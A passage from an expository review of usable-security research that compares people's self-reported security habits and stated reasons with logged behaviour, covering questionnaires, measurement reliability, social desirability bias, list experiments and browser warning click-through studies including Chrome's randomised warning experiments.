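The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who clears her history than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and perfect prediction gives 100 percent. Models that used ESBS had AUCs between 6.17 and 8.53 percent higher than models that used SeBIS, and the "N/A" answers helped. If models using SeBIS ranked 60 of every 100 pairs of people correctly (an invented figure), models using ESBS would rank about 64 to 69 correctly.

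This is good evidence that a broader questionnaire is more useful for prediction, but weaker evidence that people describe themselves correctly. Someone who says she uses antivirus software may be generally cautious and also clear her browsing history, so her answer can help the prediction even if her antivirus subscription has expired. The models also used demographic information such as age.

Sawaya and colleagues cite a study by Mahmood Sharif and others that tried to predict who would come across malicious websites. SeBIS answers had some predictive value, but their AUC was about 20 percent lower than that of behavioural data such as the kinds of websites people visited and how much they downloaded. If the behavioural data had an AUC of 80 percent, SeBIS's would be about 64 percent. Guessing achieves 50 percent, so SeBIS would improve on guessing by less than half as much as the behavioural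 data.

SeBIS has no questions about how many websites people visit or what kind. Someone who visits hundreds of obscure sites a week will come across more malicious ones than someone who reads a single newspaper, even if both are equally careful. Browsing data would therefore predict exposure to malicious sites better than SeBIS, even if both people answered every question truthfully.

SA-6 has predicted behaviour less well. According to Sawaya and colleagues, other researchers found that its scores didn't predict whether people would adopt a password meter or opt out of online tracking. Researchers still use SeBIS without records of behaviour. Computing students whom Adama and colleagues surveyed in Auckland reported moderate to good adherence to its 16 practices, but without such records, the accuracy of their answers is unknown.

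### When the record is the noisy one

Researchers who compare survey answers with recorded behaviour usually treat the record as the truth and attribute any mismatch to the survey. In *Is a Behavioral Measure the Best Estimate of Behavioral Parameters?*, Howard, Maxwell and colleagues (1980) objected that the behavioural measure is often an imperfect estimate too. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) argued that psychologists keep finding weak correlations because many behavioural measures have poor reliability and because people go through different processes when they answer a question and when they perform a task.

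Suppose Owen's employer sends him one simulated phishing email, and he clicks on it when he is late for a meeting, though he would have spotted it on another day. The record of his click is accurate, but it is a poor measure of how easily he falls for phishing in general. If he had said in a survey that he usually spots fake emails, he might have been right.

Random error of this kind makes correlations look smaller than they are. The size of the effect is given by the attenuation formula:

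observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The rest comes from random error, which doesn't systematically change how two measures vary together but does spread the scores out. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by that spread, so random error makes the correlation smaller. With a reliability of 0.4, the scores have a standard deviation 1/√0.4, or 1.58, times as large as they would have without error, so the correlation is divided by 1.58.

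As an example, suppose the true correlation between what people say and what they do is 0.6. (Wash and colleagues cite a review by Paschal Sheeran that found roughly this correlation between intentions and behaviour across many fields.) Suppose also that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measure 0.4:

1. Multiply the reliabilities: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
2. Take the square root: √0.32 ≈ 0.57.
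3. Multiply by the true correlation: 0.6 × 0.57 ≈ 0.34.

A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities would see 0.34 and conclude that people's answers are worth much less than they really are.

Recording more behaviour makes the measure of behaviour more reliable, which raises its observed correlation with survey answers even if the answers are no more honest. If a single phishing email has a reliability of 0.1, the observed correlation in this example would be only 0.17. Ten comparable emails would together have a reliability of (10 × 0.1)/(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53, and the observed correlation would rise to 0.39.

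For unreliable measurement to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to the 0.19 found for the students' passwords, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.1. A single survey question might have a reliability of 0.5, in which case the password data would need one of 0.2. That seems too low for an average over a dozen or so passwords, which people don't change from day to day. But 0.19 is only an estimate, and the top of its confidence interval is 0.35. The data therefore don't rule out a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities like those in the example, although the best guess for the true correlation is lower.

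Unreliable measurement is a weaker explanation for the behaviours in the 2017 study that showed no correlation. If the true correlation for one of them were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, a study of 122 people would detect the link about 97 percent of the time. Unreliable records could still explain the result for behaviours that are rare or vary a lot from week to week, but for the rest, a more likely explanation is that people didn't know what they did.

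The formula also accounts only for random error, and a highly reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. "Password1" has nine characters from a set of 62, which gives it an entropy of 53.6 bits. That is better than the study's average, and the password would get the same score every time, but it would be among an attacker's first guesses. Wash and colleagues acknowledge that entropy measures complexity better than it measures resistance to guessing. However, the survey had told students that good passwords include "uppercase and lowercase letters, numbers, and symbols". A student with "Password1" could fairly claim to be following most of that advice, so entropy was a reasonable way to check her answer, even though it was a poor measure of her security.

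Researchers could easily blame any disappointing result on attenuation. They can avoid this by estimating how reliable their records are, for example by checking whether people who behave riskily in odd-numbered weeks also do so in even-numbered ones.

### Answers that make people look good

Random errors cancel out over many people, so attenuation can't explain why an average is too high or too low. When Redmiles and colleagues found that survey respondents reported faster updates than the logs recorded, social desirability bias was an obvious possible explanation. According to Brenner (2016), researchers expect people to exaggerate more to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone. Merdenyan and Petrie (2018), in *Generational Differences in Password Management Behaviour*, complained that password researchers had ignored this bias and assumed that people's answers were largely accurate.

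If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same, as they did when all four students halved their answers. The bias distorts correlations when some people exaggerate more than others, so it would help to know who exaggerates more.

In *I never reuse passwords!*, Abels, Smith and Ortloff (2025) built a questionnaire to detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. They modelled it on the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a general test of this bias with 33 true-or-false statements. Some of the statements describe admirable behaviour that is rare, and the others describe discreditable behaviour that is common. Someone who claims much of the admirable behaviour and denies much of the discreditable behaviour is probably describing themselves too favourably.

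Abels and colleagues wanted statements specific to security and privacy because general statements would be jarring in a security survey, and because someone might exaggerate about passwords but not about table manners. They and their students wrote 373 candidates. For one, they adapted a Marlowe-Crowne item, replacing sneaking into a cinema with watching films illegally. They removed duplicates and unsuitable items, consulted experts and tested the rest on volunteers, eventually keeping 13. The pilots, development and validation involved 1,167 people.

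Abels and colleagues compared the new scale with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of respondent pairs that the two scales put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.43, so if there were no ties, the scales agreed on about 71 percent of pairs. The new scale's tau was only 0.26 with a second general scale and 0.17 with a scale designed for another specific subject. The researchers conclude that people's tendency to make themselves look good about security is related to their general tendency to do so, but distinct from it.

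People also disagree about which behaviours are socially desirable. In a small pilot, participants with a background in computer science gave a median desirability rating of 6 out of 7 to reading the terms and conditions, while the others gave it 4. Abels and colleagues therefore designed the scale for people without such a background. They asked a representative US sample of 867 more such people which behaviours they considered desirable. Researchers can use the results to give more weight to statements about behaviours that more people consider desirable.

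The scale can make honest people look like exaggerators, because some people really do the admirable things they claim. Suppose that 5 percent of people read every privacy policy and say so, and that 20 percent of the rest falsely claim to. Then 24 percent of people make the claim, and about a fifth of them are telling the truth. Someone who makes several such claims is more likely to be exaggerating, but a very careful person might do all of these things. If a researcher marks down the password answers of everyone with a high score, she will correct for exaggeration but wrongly penalise careful people. The scale is also a self-report, and the correlations above compare it only with other self-reports, so they don't show how much closer adjusted answers would come to logged behaviour.

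### Letting people hide in a crowd

Another approach is to make people more comfortable giving embarrassing answers. Abels and colleagues cite a study in which people admitted more when they answered alone on a computer. But they also cite meta-analyses that found the method of collecting answers made a negligible difference, so changing the method may not help much.

In a randomised response survey, a device such as a coin decides whether each person has to answer truthfully. For example, anyone who gets heads says "yes", and anyone who gets tails gives a true answer. If 60 percent say "yes", about 50 points come from people who got heads and 10 from the half who got tails, so an estimated 20 percent of people have done what the question asks about. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that particular person has done it. But when Coutts and Jann tested the method in a survey that people filled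 in themselves, they had problems with it and found the list experiment more promising.

A list experiment can also measure the bias if researchers combine it with a direct question. Suppose they want to know how many students use at least one password on more than one website, and they divide 1,500 students at random into three equal groups:

1. The first group sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true. The average is 1.80.
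2. The second group sees the same four plus "I use at least one password on more than one website". The average is 2.50, so an estimated 70 percent of students re-use a password.
3. The third group answers a direct question about re-use, and 50 percent admit to it.

The 20-point difference between the second and third results is an estimate of how many students re-use a password but won't admit it openly.

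The harmless statements that provide this privacy also add noise, which makes the estimate less precise. If the counts in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore extends about 12 points either side of the 70 percent estimate, compared with about 4 points for the direct question. To match the direct question's precision, the researchers would need eight times as many students in each of the two list groups. The 20-point estimate for concealment could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points.

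Because students report only how many statements on the list are true of them, researchers can't tell which students re-use passwords and so can't compare each student's answer with her log. The method can therefore correct the average for the group, but not how individual students rank. It also fails to protect a student if all five statements are true of her, because her count then reveals that she re-uses passwords. To make this less likely, the harmless statements should include some that few people would agree with.

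The list also can't reveal what students don't know, just as it couldn't reveal the effect of the buttons on Ines. If the true figure were 85 percent, the share that Wash and colleagues found in their logs, the list would have recovered the 20 points that students concealed but still fallen 15 points short. Some of that gap could be due to chance. The rest would come from students who forgot an old account, misread the statement or didn't count a password they use on a site they rarely visit.

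## Whether stated reasons match what moved the decision

A log can confirm that Ines waited nineteen days to update her browser, but it doesn't contain her reason. Researchers can still test reasons like hers on a group of people, by changing one feature of a message and seeing what happens to both the decisions and the explanations. To find out whether people put off updates because of restarts, they could:

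1. Show half the group, chosen at random, an update message that mentions a restart, and show the other half the same message without it.
2. Compare how long the two halves wait.
3. Ask everyone what put them off updating, and compare how many in each half cite the restart.

The answers to the last question give a likelihood ratio, which is the share of people who cite the restart when the message mentions one divided by the share who cite it when the message doesn't. If both shares are 30 percent, the ratio is 1, and a researcher can't use the answer to infer which message a person saw. If the shares are 30 and 10 percent, the ratio is 3. Suppose a researcher thinks Ines was equally likely to have seen either message. If she cites the restart, the odds are 3 to 1 that her message mentioned one. If she doesn't, the researcher learns less, because the odds are 70 to 90, or about 0.78 to 1.

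A high ratio shows only that people noticed the restart. They might cite it more often when the message mentions it without waiting any longer. Nisbett and Wilson's readers similarly credited a description of a messy crib that had no detectable effect on them. A feature can also influence people who don't cite it, as when the position of the stockings changed which pair shoppers chose and none of them mentioned position. A stated reason passes the test only if the feature changes both what people do and what they cite. Even then, as with Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio, the people who cite the feature may not be the ones it influenced.

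### Eleven update messages

Redmiles and colleagues came close to running this test on software updates. They had records from 517,932 home computers that had installed one of 11 updates to Flash, Adobe Reader, Opera or Firefox, released between 2009 and 2012. They compared these with 2,092 responses to their 2018 survey, which used the original update messages.

The median respondent expected to update within a week, while the median computer took between one week and a month. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers timed the computers from the day the update came out, but asked respondents how soon they would update after seeing the message. Someone who switched on an old laptop ten days after the release and updated at once would count as having taken a few weeks.

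The researchers asked some randomly chosen respondents what they would tell a friend who had seen the message. Survey researchers often ask about friends to get around people's wish to look good, but here the median advice was to update immediately, which was further from the records than respondents' answers about their own plans. Respondents seem to have known what they ought to do and expected to do it a little later themselves. A sample chosen to resemble the US population also gave earlier update times than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so better sampling didn't bring the answers closer to the records either.

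In both the survey and the records, people who were generally slow to update were also slow to install the update in question, but the link was much stronger in the survey. Redmiles and colleagues measured it with odds ratios, where the odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each step towards slower general habits, such as from "within a week" to "within a few weeks", multiplied the odds of a slower answer in the survey by an average of 5.85, but multiplied the odds of a slower installation in the records by only 1.55. For someone with an even chance of taking more than a week, one such step would raise that chance to 85 percent according to the survey and 61 percent according to the records.

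Respondents answered both questions in a survey that took less than five minutes, so they may have based both answers on the same self-image as prompt or slow. Real updates arrive on different days, and a usually prompt person may be busy on some of them. "I always install updates" is therefore partly true as a reason, but habit seems to explain less of what people do than their answers suggest.

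### Which way the message features point

Redmiles and colleagues also compared messages with different wording, and these results are harder to interpret. They numbered the speeds from 1 for the fastest to 4 for the slowest, so an odds ratio above 1 should mean slower updating. They follow this rule when they describe the effects of crashes and of different programs. But when they describe the effects of a message's text, they reverse it:

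| Feature of the message | Odds ratio in the records | Effect as described | Effect implied by the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a restart (Reader) | 0.53 in the text, 0.86 in a table | Slower updating | Faster updating |
| Each extra word (Flash) | 0.98 | Slower updating | Faster updating |
| Mentions only security (Flash) | 3.33 | Faster updating | Slower updating |

The restart result, which compares two Reader messages, can be checked independently. The message that mentions a restart is from 2010, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers report that people installed the 2010 Reader update faster than the 2012 one. So the message that mentioned a restart seems to have gone with faster updating, as the coding implies. But the prospect of a restart probably didn't encourage anyone to update. The two updates came out two years apart, so some other difference between them is a more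 likely explanation.

The security result has the same weakness, because the two Flash messages that mention only security were also the oldest of the six. People in earlier studies said they prioritize security updates. If the coding is right, the records suggest the opposite, but they can't show whether the wording or the date made the difference. Nobody assigned the messages at random, so even a strong link between wording and behavior wouldn't prove that the wording influenced anyone.

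None of the three features had a significant effect on how soon survey respondents said they would update. The restart result may not mean much, because the comparison included only 386 respondents. A sample of that size would usually miss an odds ratio of 0.86, though it would probably detect one of 0.53. The security result is harder to dismiss. An effect as large as the one in the records, in either direction, should have been obvious among the 1,149 respondents who saw Flash messages, but the survey's odds ratio was 1.05.

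### Reasons that fit any message

The survey itself tests people's reasons more directly, because the researchers knew which message each respondent had seen. They checked whether respondents' reasons for and against updating were related to the message, which amounts to testing whether each likelihood ratio differed from 1 by more than chance would explain.

| Reason | Compared with | Related? |
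|---|---|---|
| Against: a restart, or lack of time | Whether the message mentions a restart | No (p = 0.38) |
| For: no restart, or a quick update | Whether the message mentions a restart | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Against: unwanted features | Whether the message mentions only security | No (p = 0.82) |
| For: wanted features | Whether the message mentions only security | No (p = 0.07) |
| Against: the software is unimportant or its maker untrustworthy | Which program it is | Yes (p = 0.02) |
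| For: the software is important or its maker trustworthy | Which program it is | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Respondents who objected to a restart or to the time an update would take were not detectably more likely to have seen a message that mentioned a restart. Those who said they didn't want the new features were about as likely as anyone else to have seen a message that mentioned no features. The researchers could therefore have inferred almost nothing about which message a respondent had seen from an answer such as "I wouldn't want to restart".

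Even where the restart made a detectable difference, the link was weak. With about 2,000 respondents, the reported test statistic of 6.39 corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.06. If, for example, half the respondents had seen each kind of message and 30 percent had ticked the reason overall, a correlation of that size would mean that about 32.5 percent of one half and 27.5 percent of the other ticked it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

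Reasons related to the program matched behavior better. They varied with the program in the message, and the program was linked to updating speed in both the survey and the records. People updated Firefox and Reader faster than Flash, and survey respondents said they would. The match was imperfect, since people updated Opera fastest of all, but respondents didn't say they would update it any faster than Flash. People who install Opera may also be quick to update everything.

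The checklist of reasons against updating included "The software or my computer crashed more after I have updated in the past". Respondents who ticked this or a similar reason were more likely to report such crashes elsewhere in the survey, so their answers were consistent. But in the records, people whose program had crashed more after earlier updates installed the next one slightly faster (an odds ratio of 0.89) rather than more slowly, perhaps because they hoped it would fix the problem.

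### Inattention or rationalisation

The reasons respondents gave about restarts and features might be rationalisations. People already know that restarts are annoying, so they can cite them whatever the message says. Respondents may also have barely read the message. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 50 cents for the whole survey, and reading carefully wouldn't have earned them any more.

When Redmiles and colleagues removed everyone whose reasons contradicted the message, they still found no significant effect of restarts, length or security-only wording among the remaining 981 respondents. This is only slight evidence against inattention as the explanation, because the filter misses people who skimmed the message and happened to tick reasons that fit it. It also left just 301 respondents who had seen a Flash message and 219 who had seen one for Reader.

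Asking respondents whether the message mentioned a restart would have helped. If they correctly remembered that it didn't and still cited the restart as a reason, inattention couldn't explain their answer. Even then, some might reasonably have been answering about updates in general.

The gap of several years between the records and the survey is a problem for the comparison of speeds, especially since automatic updates became more common in between. The researchers doubt that it matters much, because people became faster at updating some programs and slower at others over the years covered by the records, and the habits reported in 2018 were similar to those in an older survey of 2,000 people. The gap doesn't affect the mismatch between reasons and messages, because both come from the 2018 survey.

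A more serious limitation is that respondents only imagined the decision, so they had no work to lose in a restart and no new features to get used to. In a real decision, the restart might matter much more, and people might cite it mainly when it applied. The survey shows that people readily give reasons unrelated to a message on a page, but not how often they do so after a real update.

### "I knew the site"

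Owen's explanation for clicking through a warning has better support. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014. Owen's warning was about a certificate, not malware, but people can dismiss either kind because they trust the site. Users clicked through 25.4 percent of the warnings for sites in their browsing history and 13.1 percent of those for new sites.

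If familiarity were the only difference between these two sets of warnings, roughly half of the click-throughs on familiar sites (13.1 of every 25.4) would have happened even if the sites had been unfamiliar. "I knew the site" would then correctly explain only about half of those click-throughs.

The sites probably differed in more than familiarity. People are likely to return to sites they enjoy or need, so they may have had more reason to click. The daily click-through rate for familiar sites ranged from 15.6 to 54.3 percent, so something else was also affecting their decisions. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but suggested news reports, word of mouth and how much people wanted to visit the sites.

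In a separate experiment, Almuhimedi and colleagues asked people to imagine seeing the warning on the way to YouTube and on the way to an obscure blog. When asked what they themselves would do, 37 percent said they would continue to YouTube and 3 percent to the blog. Many explained that they used YouTube all the time or had never heard of the blog. The site's reputation changed both what people said they would do and the reasons they gave. However, the decisions were imaginary, and everyone saw both versions, which made the difference between them obvious.

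The researchers also varied where the link to YouTube came from. Some participants wrote that they would trust a link from a Facebook friend, or that they were suspicious of websites that publish song lyrics. But 31 percent would continue from the friend's link and 27 percent from the lyrics site, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants may still have been right about their own reasons, since averages can hide differences between individuals.

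A reason can also be the true cause of a decision and still be a bad reason. Participants thought a malware warning about YouTube was probably a mistake, but Chrome's malware warnings were rarely wrong, and attackers sometimes compromise reputable sites.

With other warnings, people have more grounds for suspecting a false alarm. Krol, Moroz and Sasse (2012), in *Don't work. Can't work?*, asked 120 people to bring their own laptops and try a tool for summarising academic articles. While using it, they got a warning about downloading a PDF. All of them noticed it, and 98 downloaded the file anyway. Krol and colleagues attribute this to false alarms and to how often people see warnings.

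False alarms could plausibly lead people to ignore security warnings, but a participant who said "these warnings are always wrong" might be repeating a common belief rather than explaining why she ignored one. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare people who had experienced different numbers of false alarms. If false alarms are the cause and people know it, those who have had more of them should be more likely both to ignore the warning and to give that reason.

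### Information people never looked at

Researchers can sometimes rule out a reason for a person's decision by checking whether she had the information that reason depends on. Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas (2020), in *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?*, did this with 75 people at an IT conference in the Czech Republic. Each participant investigated five website certificates and rated their trust in a connection to each site from 0 to 6. One certificate had expired a week earlier. The error message showed that it had expired but not when, so participants had to open the certificate to find the date.

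Afterwards, 58 participants said they would have given a different rating if the certificate had expired more recently or longer ago, but only 36 of them had checked the date. (The paper gives this as 65 percent, although 36 out of 58 is 62 percent.) The exact date couldn't have influenced the ratings given by the other 22.

These people weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because the question was about other certificates they might have seen. When Ukrop and colleagues asked for ratings of such certificates, the average fell from 3.64 for one that expired a day ago to 0.47 for one that expired a year ago. A person can care about the date when someone mentions it and never think to look it up. If so, her answer correctly suggests that putting the date in the error message would affect her decisions, but it doesn't explain the decisions she makes now.

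The same study included a small version of the full test, in which researchers gave randomly chosen participants clearer error messages and new documentation that explained the risks. One of the five certificates was self-signed, meaning only its creator vouched for it. Participants who saw the usual messages gave it an average trust rating of 2.32, compared with 1.35 among those who saw the new ones. In the recorded interviews, 2 of 39 people with the usual messages mentioned that an attacker might be involved, compared with 6 of 28 with the new ones.

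Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 4, and trust changed in the direction expected if the risk of attack had influenced people. But the ratio depends on eight people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 19. The interviewers also asked participants to explain what was wrong with each certificate, not why they trusted or distrusted it. Some participants who mentioned an attack may have been repeating what they had read in the documentation.

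### Reasons for granting permissions

Apps often display a short explanation when they ask to use a phone's camera or location. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, tested such explanations on 960 people. They combined phrases into 320 versions, showed each person four at random, and asked whether they would allow the app access. Participants also rated how well informed they felt, how satisfied they were with the decision and how much control they had over it.

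The results imply that a typical participant would agree to a vague request, such as one stating that the app can't work correctly without the permission, about 64 percent of the time. Changing one part of the explanation had these effects:

| Change to the explanation | Estimated chance of agreeing | Did people feel better informed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | |
| It promises not to collect or transfer personal data | 72% | Yes |
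| It mentions that people can change their minds later | 69% | No clear difference |
| It gives a specific purpose, such as scanning documents | 66% (could be chance) | Yes |
| It refers people to the privacy policy | 65% (could be chance) | Yes |
| It begins "We would like" | 56% | No clear difference |

Participants felt better informed when the app gave a specific purpose for the permission, but this didn't detectably change how often they agreed. Mentioning the privacy policy also made them feel better informed, although the mention contained no information about the permission. By contrast, the phrase "We would like" made them less likely to agree, without clearly affecting how they felt about the decision. Elbitar and colleagues suspect that the polite wording made the permission sound optional.

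The participants rated their decisions but didn't explain them, so the experiment can't show whether their reasons would have been accurate, though it suggests how they might not be. Someone who felt well informed might say she agreed because the app told her what the camera was for, even if she would have agreed to the vague request too. Few people would say they refused because the app asked politely, even if that was why.

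The researchers had already assigned the wording at random, so they could have completed the test by asking people why they agreed and counting how many cited the safety of their data. If 30 percent cited it after reading the promise and 25 percent cited it without the promise, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, even though the promise made people more likely to agree. The promise would then be a cause that people mostly failed to report.

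Researchers can also study real decisions, but the problem of separating cause from effect returns. Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025), in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, compared explanations on websites with Chrome's records of how often users granted permissions. Layout was associated with larger differences in grant rates than wording was. Positive wording was associated with an 18 percent increase, while an overlay covering the page before or during the request was associated with a 41 percent increase. People might not think to mention an overlay as an influence, just as they might not mention the colour of the button in Ines's update prompt.

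However, websites that use overlays may differ in other ways. On 14 pages, the text only indicated that the site was waiting for a camera or other device to load, and the median grant rate was 91.9 percent. Those words probably didn't persuade anyone, since people who have just tried to start a video call will usually turn on the camera.

Bhardwaj, Hellenthal and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices about mobile permissions begin to take shape long before the request appears, under influences such as their need for the app, the type of app and its reviews. If Ines says she gave a map app her location because she needed directions, an experiment on the wording of the request can't show whether she is right. Researchers would have to vary how badly people needed directions and see whether this changed both how often they agreed to share their location and how often they gave that reason.

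## What observed behaviour shows and what it leaves out

Researchers could observe behaviour instead of relying on people's uneven accounts of what they do and why. Counting how often users click through certificate warnings, for example, doesn't require them to understand a question, remember what they did months ago or admit to it. It also avoids making security the subject, because users encounter the warnings while trying to do something else.

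Browser warnings are a good test of this approach because researchers have studied them with surveys, in laboratories and in ordinary use, and the results differ widely.

### Warnings in the laboratory

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an early experiment from 2006, in which Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell fake websites from real ones. A certificate warning appeared at the last site. Fifteen people quickly clicked through it without reading it, and only one participant could later tell the researchers what it had said.

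In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 409 people online about certificate warnings from three browsers, and fewer than half said they would continue to the website. The team then brought 100 people into a laboratory to look up information on the websites of their bank and a university library. Between 55 and 100 percent clicked through the warnings, depending on the browser and the site. This doesn't prove that the survey respondents misjudged themselves, because only the people in the laboratory had a task to finish.

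In a laboratory, researchers can show every participant the same warning during the same task, so differences in what people were trying to do can't explain the results. But the danger is usually simulated, and participants may act as if it isn't real. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53 percent of 57 participants clicked through a warning at a bank's website. Some were playing a role and typing invented passwords. Among those who used their own passwords, 36 percent clicked through.

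Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's experiment in 2011 with a more representative sample. At the bank's website, 80 percent of the Firefox users and 72 percent of the Internet Explorer users clicked through the warning. Afterwards, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated the rates in both experiments. Distler, Fassl and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation*, also cite this experiment as one in which people's statements about security didn't match their actions.

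The conclusion about the laboratory depends partly on the reasons participants gave. "I felt safe here" may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse for someone who has just ignored a security warning in front of a researcher. Checking that explanation required finding out what people do at home.

### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt did this with telemetry, the usage reports that a browser automatically sends to its maker if the user has agreed to share them. In the early summer of 2013, they recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These were the click-through rates:

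| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. This contradicted many security experts' belief that users ignore warnings almost automatically. Felten and McGraw, for example, had written that people would choose dancing pigs over security.

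Firefox's certificate warning had the same layout as the one that 55 to 80 percent of people clicked through in the two laboratory experiments. The much lower rate in the field, 33 percent, supports what Sotirakopoulos's participants said about the laboratory. The evidence is inconclusive, because Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had changed the warning's wording in the meantime. The field rate also comes from people using a test version of Firefox, who met the warning on all kinds of websites.

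These rates are now history. They describe the browsers of 2013, and Google replaced Chrome's certificate warning the following year.

### What a click-through rate counts

A click-through rate measured in the field depends on what the browser counts as a warning. Across all the certificate warnings that Firefox counted, the rate was 4.3 percent. Many of those warnings appeared in frames within a larger page, where users might not have noticed them. When Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that filled the whole tab, the rate rose to 33.0 percent.

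Browsers also differ in how often they repeat a warning. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a woman who meets two sites with faulty certificates. She leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a clickthrough rate of 50 percent. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90 percent, although she visits the same pages.

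Repeated false alarms make a browser less credible, but a browser that never asks again can make one mistake permanent, so neither policy is obviously right. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) found four different policies among eight major browsers. A months-long field experiment compared six policies and found substantial differences between them.

Even a well-defined clickthrough rate doesn't show whether people read the warning. Akhawe and Felt found some clues in Chrome's timing data. Of the people who clicked through certificate warnings, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than the others, as one would expect from habituation, the weakening of a response after repeated exposure.

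Some users were clearly paying attention. Chrome showed users what was wrong with the certificate, and they clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, the last dialog before continuing had a ticked box for remembering the decision. Users unticked it 21.3 percent of the time, so those who did must have read at least that option.

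A user who quickly clicks through a security warning may still be making an informed decision. For example, they may have phoned a supplier, learned that its certificate had lapsed, and now recognise the warning. An earlier study cited by Akhawe and Felt found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false warnings. Almuhimedi and colleagues' analysis of malware warnings also suggests that some users consider what they know about a site.

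Akhawe and Felt also found that people who used Linux or test versions of a browser often clicked through more warnings than other users. These people probably have more technical skill than average. They may be better at recognising false alarms, or they may be overconfident, but the log would show the same click in either case.

### Two designs and a random choice

Several things could explain the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's certificate warnings. Firefox's design might have been more persuasive. Chrome repeated its warnings, as in the example of the woman with two faulty sites. Chrome also didn't let people click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful if they'd had the choice. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could account for up to 15 points. The two browsers might also have attracted different kinds of people.

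An invented example shows why a log can't separate such explanations. Suppose that one browser has a plain warning and another has a bold one. The first browser's users see 80 percent of their warnings on sites they know, while the second browser's users see 80 percent of theirs on unfamiliar sites:

| | Plain warning | Bold warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate on known sites | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
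| Click-through rate on unfamiliar sites | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Overall rate in each browser's log | 80% | 32% | 48 points |
| Overall rate if one browser assigns the two designs at random, with half of all warnings on known sites | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The two logs show a 48-point reduction with the bold design, but most of it comes from differences in the sites users visited. If a single browser showed each user one of the two designs at random, both groups would visit about the same mixture of sites, and the difference would shrink to 15 points. With 1,000 people in each group and one warning each, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 19 points.

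If the logs recorded which sites people knew, a researcher could adjust for that without an experiment. But she would also need to think of every other difference between the two browsers' users and have data on it. Apart from chance variation, random assignment balances all these differences, including any nobody has thought of.

When each user sees only one of two warnings, asking them what they would have done with the other would only produce a guess.

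As with the stockings, though, the experiment can't show which people the difference affected. If the bold warning never makes anyone more likely to continue, then 15 of every 65 people who clicked through the plain warning, or 23 percent, would have stopped at the bold one. If it annoys some people into continuing, that share is higher, because the two effects partly cancel out in the average.

### Chrome's experiments

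Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014). Over ten days in August 2013, they showed Chrome users one of seven certificate warnings and collected data on 130,754 of them. The first time a copy of Chrome began to load such a warning, it had a 1.4 percent chance of being assigned to each of the seven groups. Everyone else got the ordinary warning and wasn't in the study.

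People clicked through 67.9 percent of Chrome's standard warnings and 56.1 percent of those that imitated Firefox's, so the design accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The imitation left out Firefox's final dialog, which Chrome couldn't yet reproduce. About 15 percent of the people who reached that dialog in Firefox turned back, so adding it might have lowered Chrome's rate by another 8 points (15 percent of 56.1). Felt and colleagues therefore attributed between 12 and 20 points to design.

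They also tested some popular ideas about what makes a warning persuasive. Other research had suggested that people behave better when a picture of a person seems to be watching them. Adding a policeman to Chrome's warning left the rate at 68.9 percent, and removing the human figure from the imitation Firefox warning left it at 55.9 percent. A drawing of a criminal lowered the rate to 66.5 percent, a statistically significant but hardly useful change. Requiring a second click had almost no effect, since 98 percent of those who clicked the first button also clicked the second.

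After ruling out other explanations, the researchers suspected Firefox's wording, its layout or its choice of default button. A second experiment, in the summer of 2014, separated the effects of wording and design. For *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wrote a shorter, less technical warning. They also made the safe option a bright blue button and the other option a grey text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Ines's imaginary update prompt used the same technique to highlight the less safe option, with "Later" in blue and "Install" in grey.

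The team randomly assigned users of test versions of Chrome to one of four warnings:

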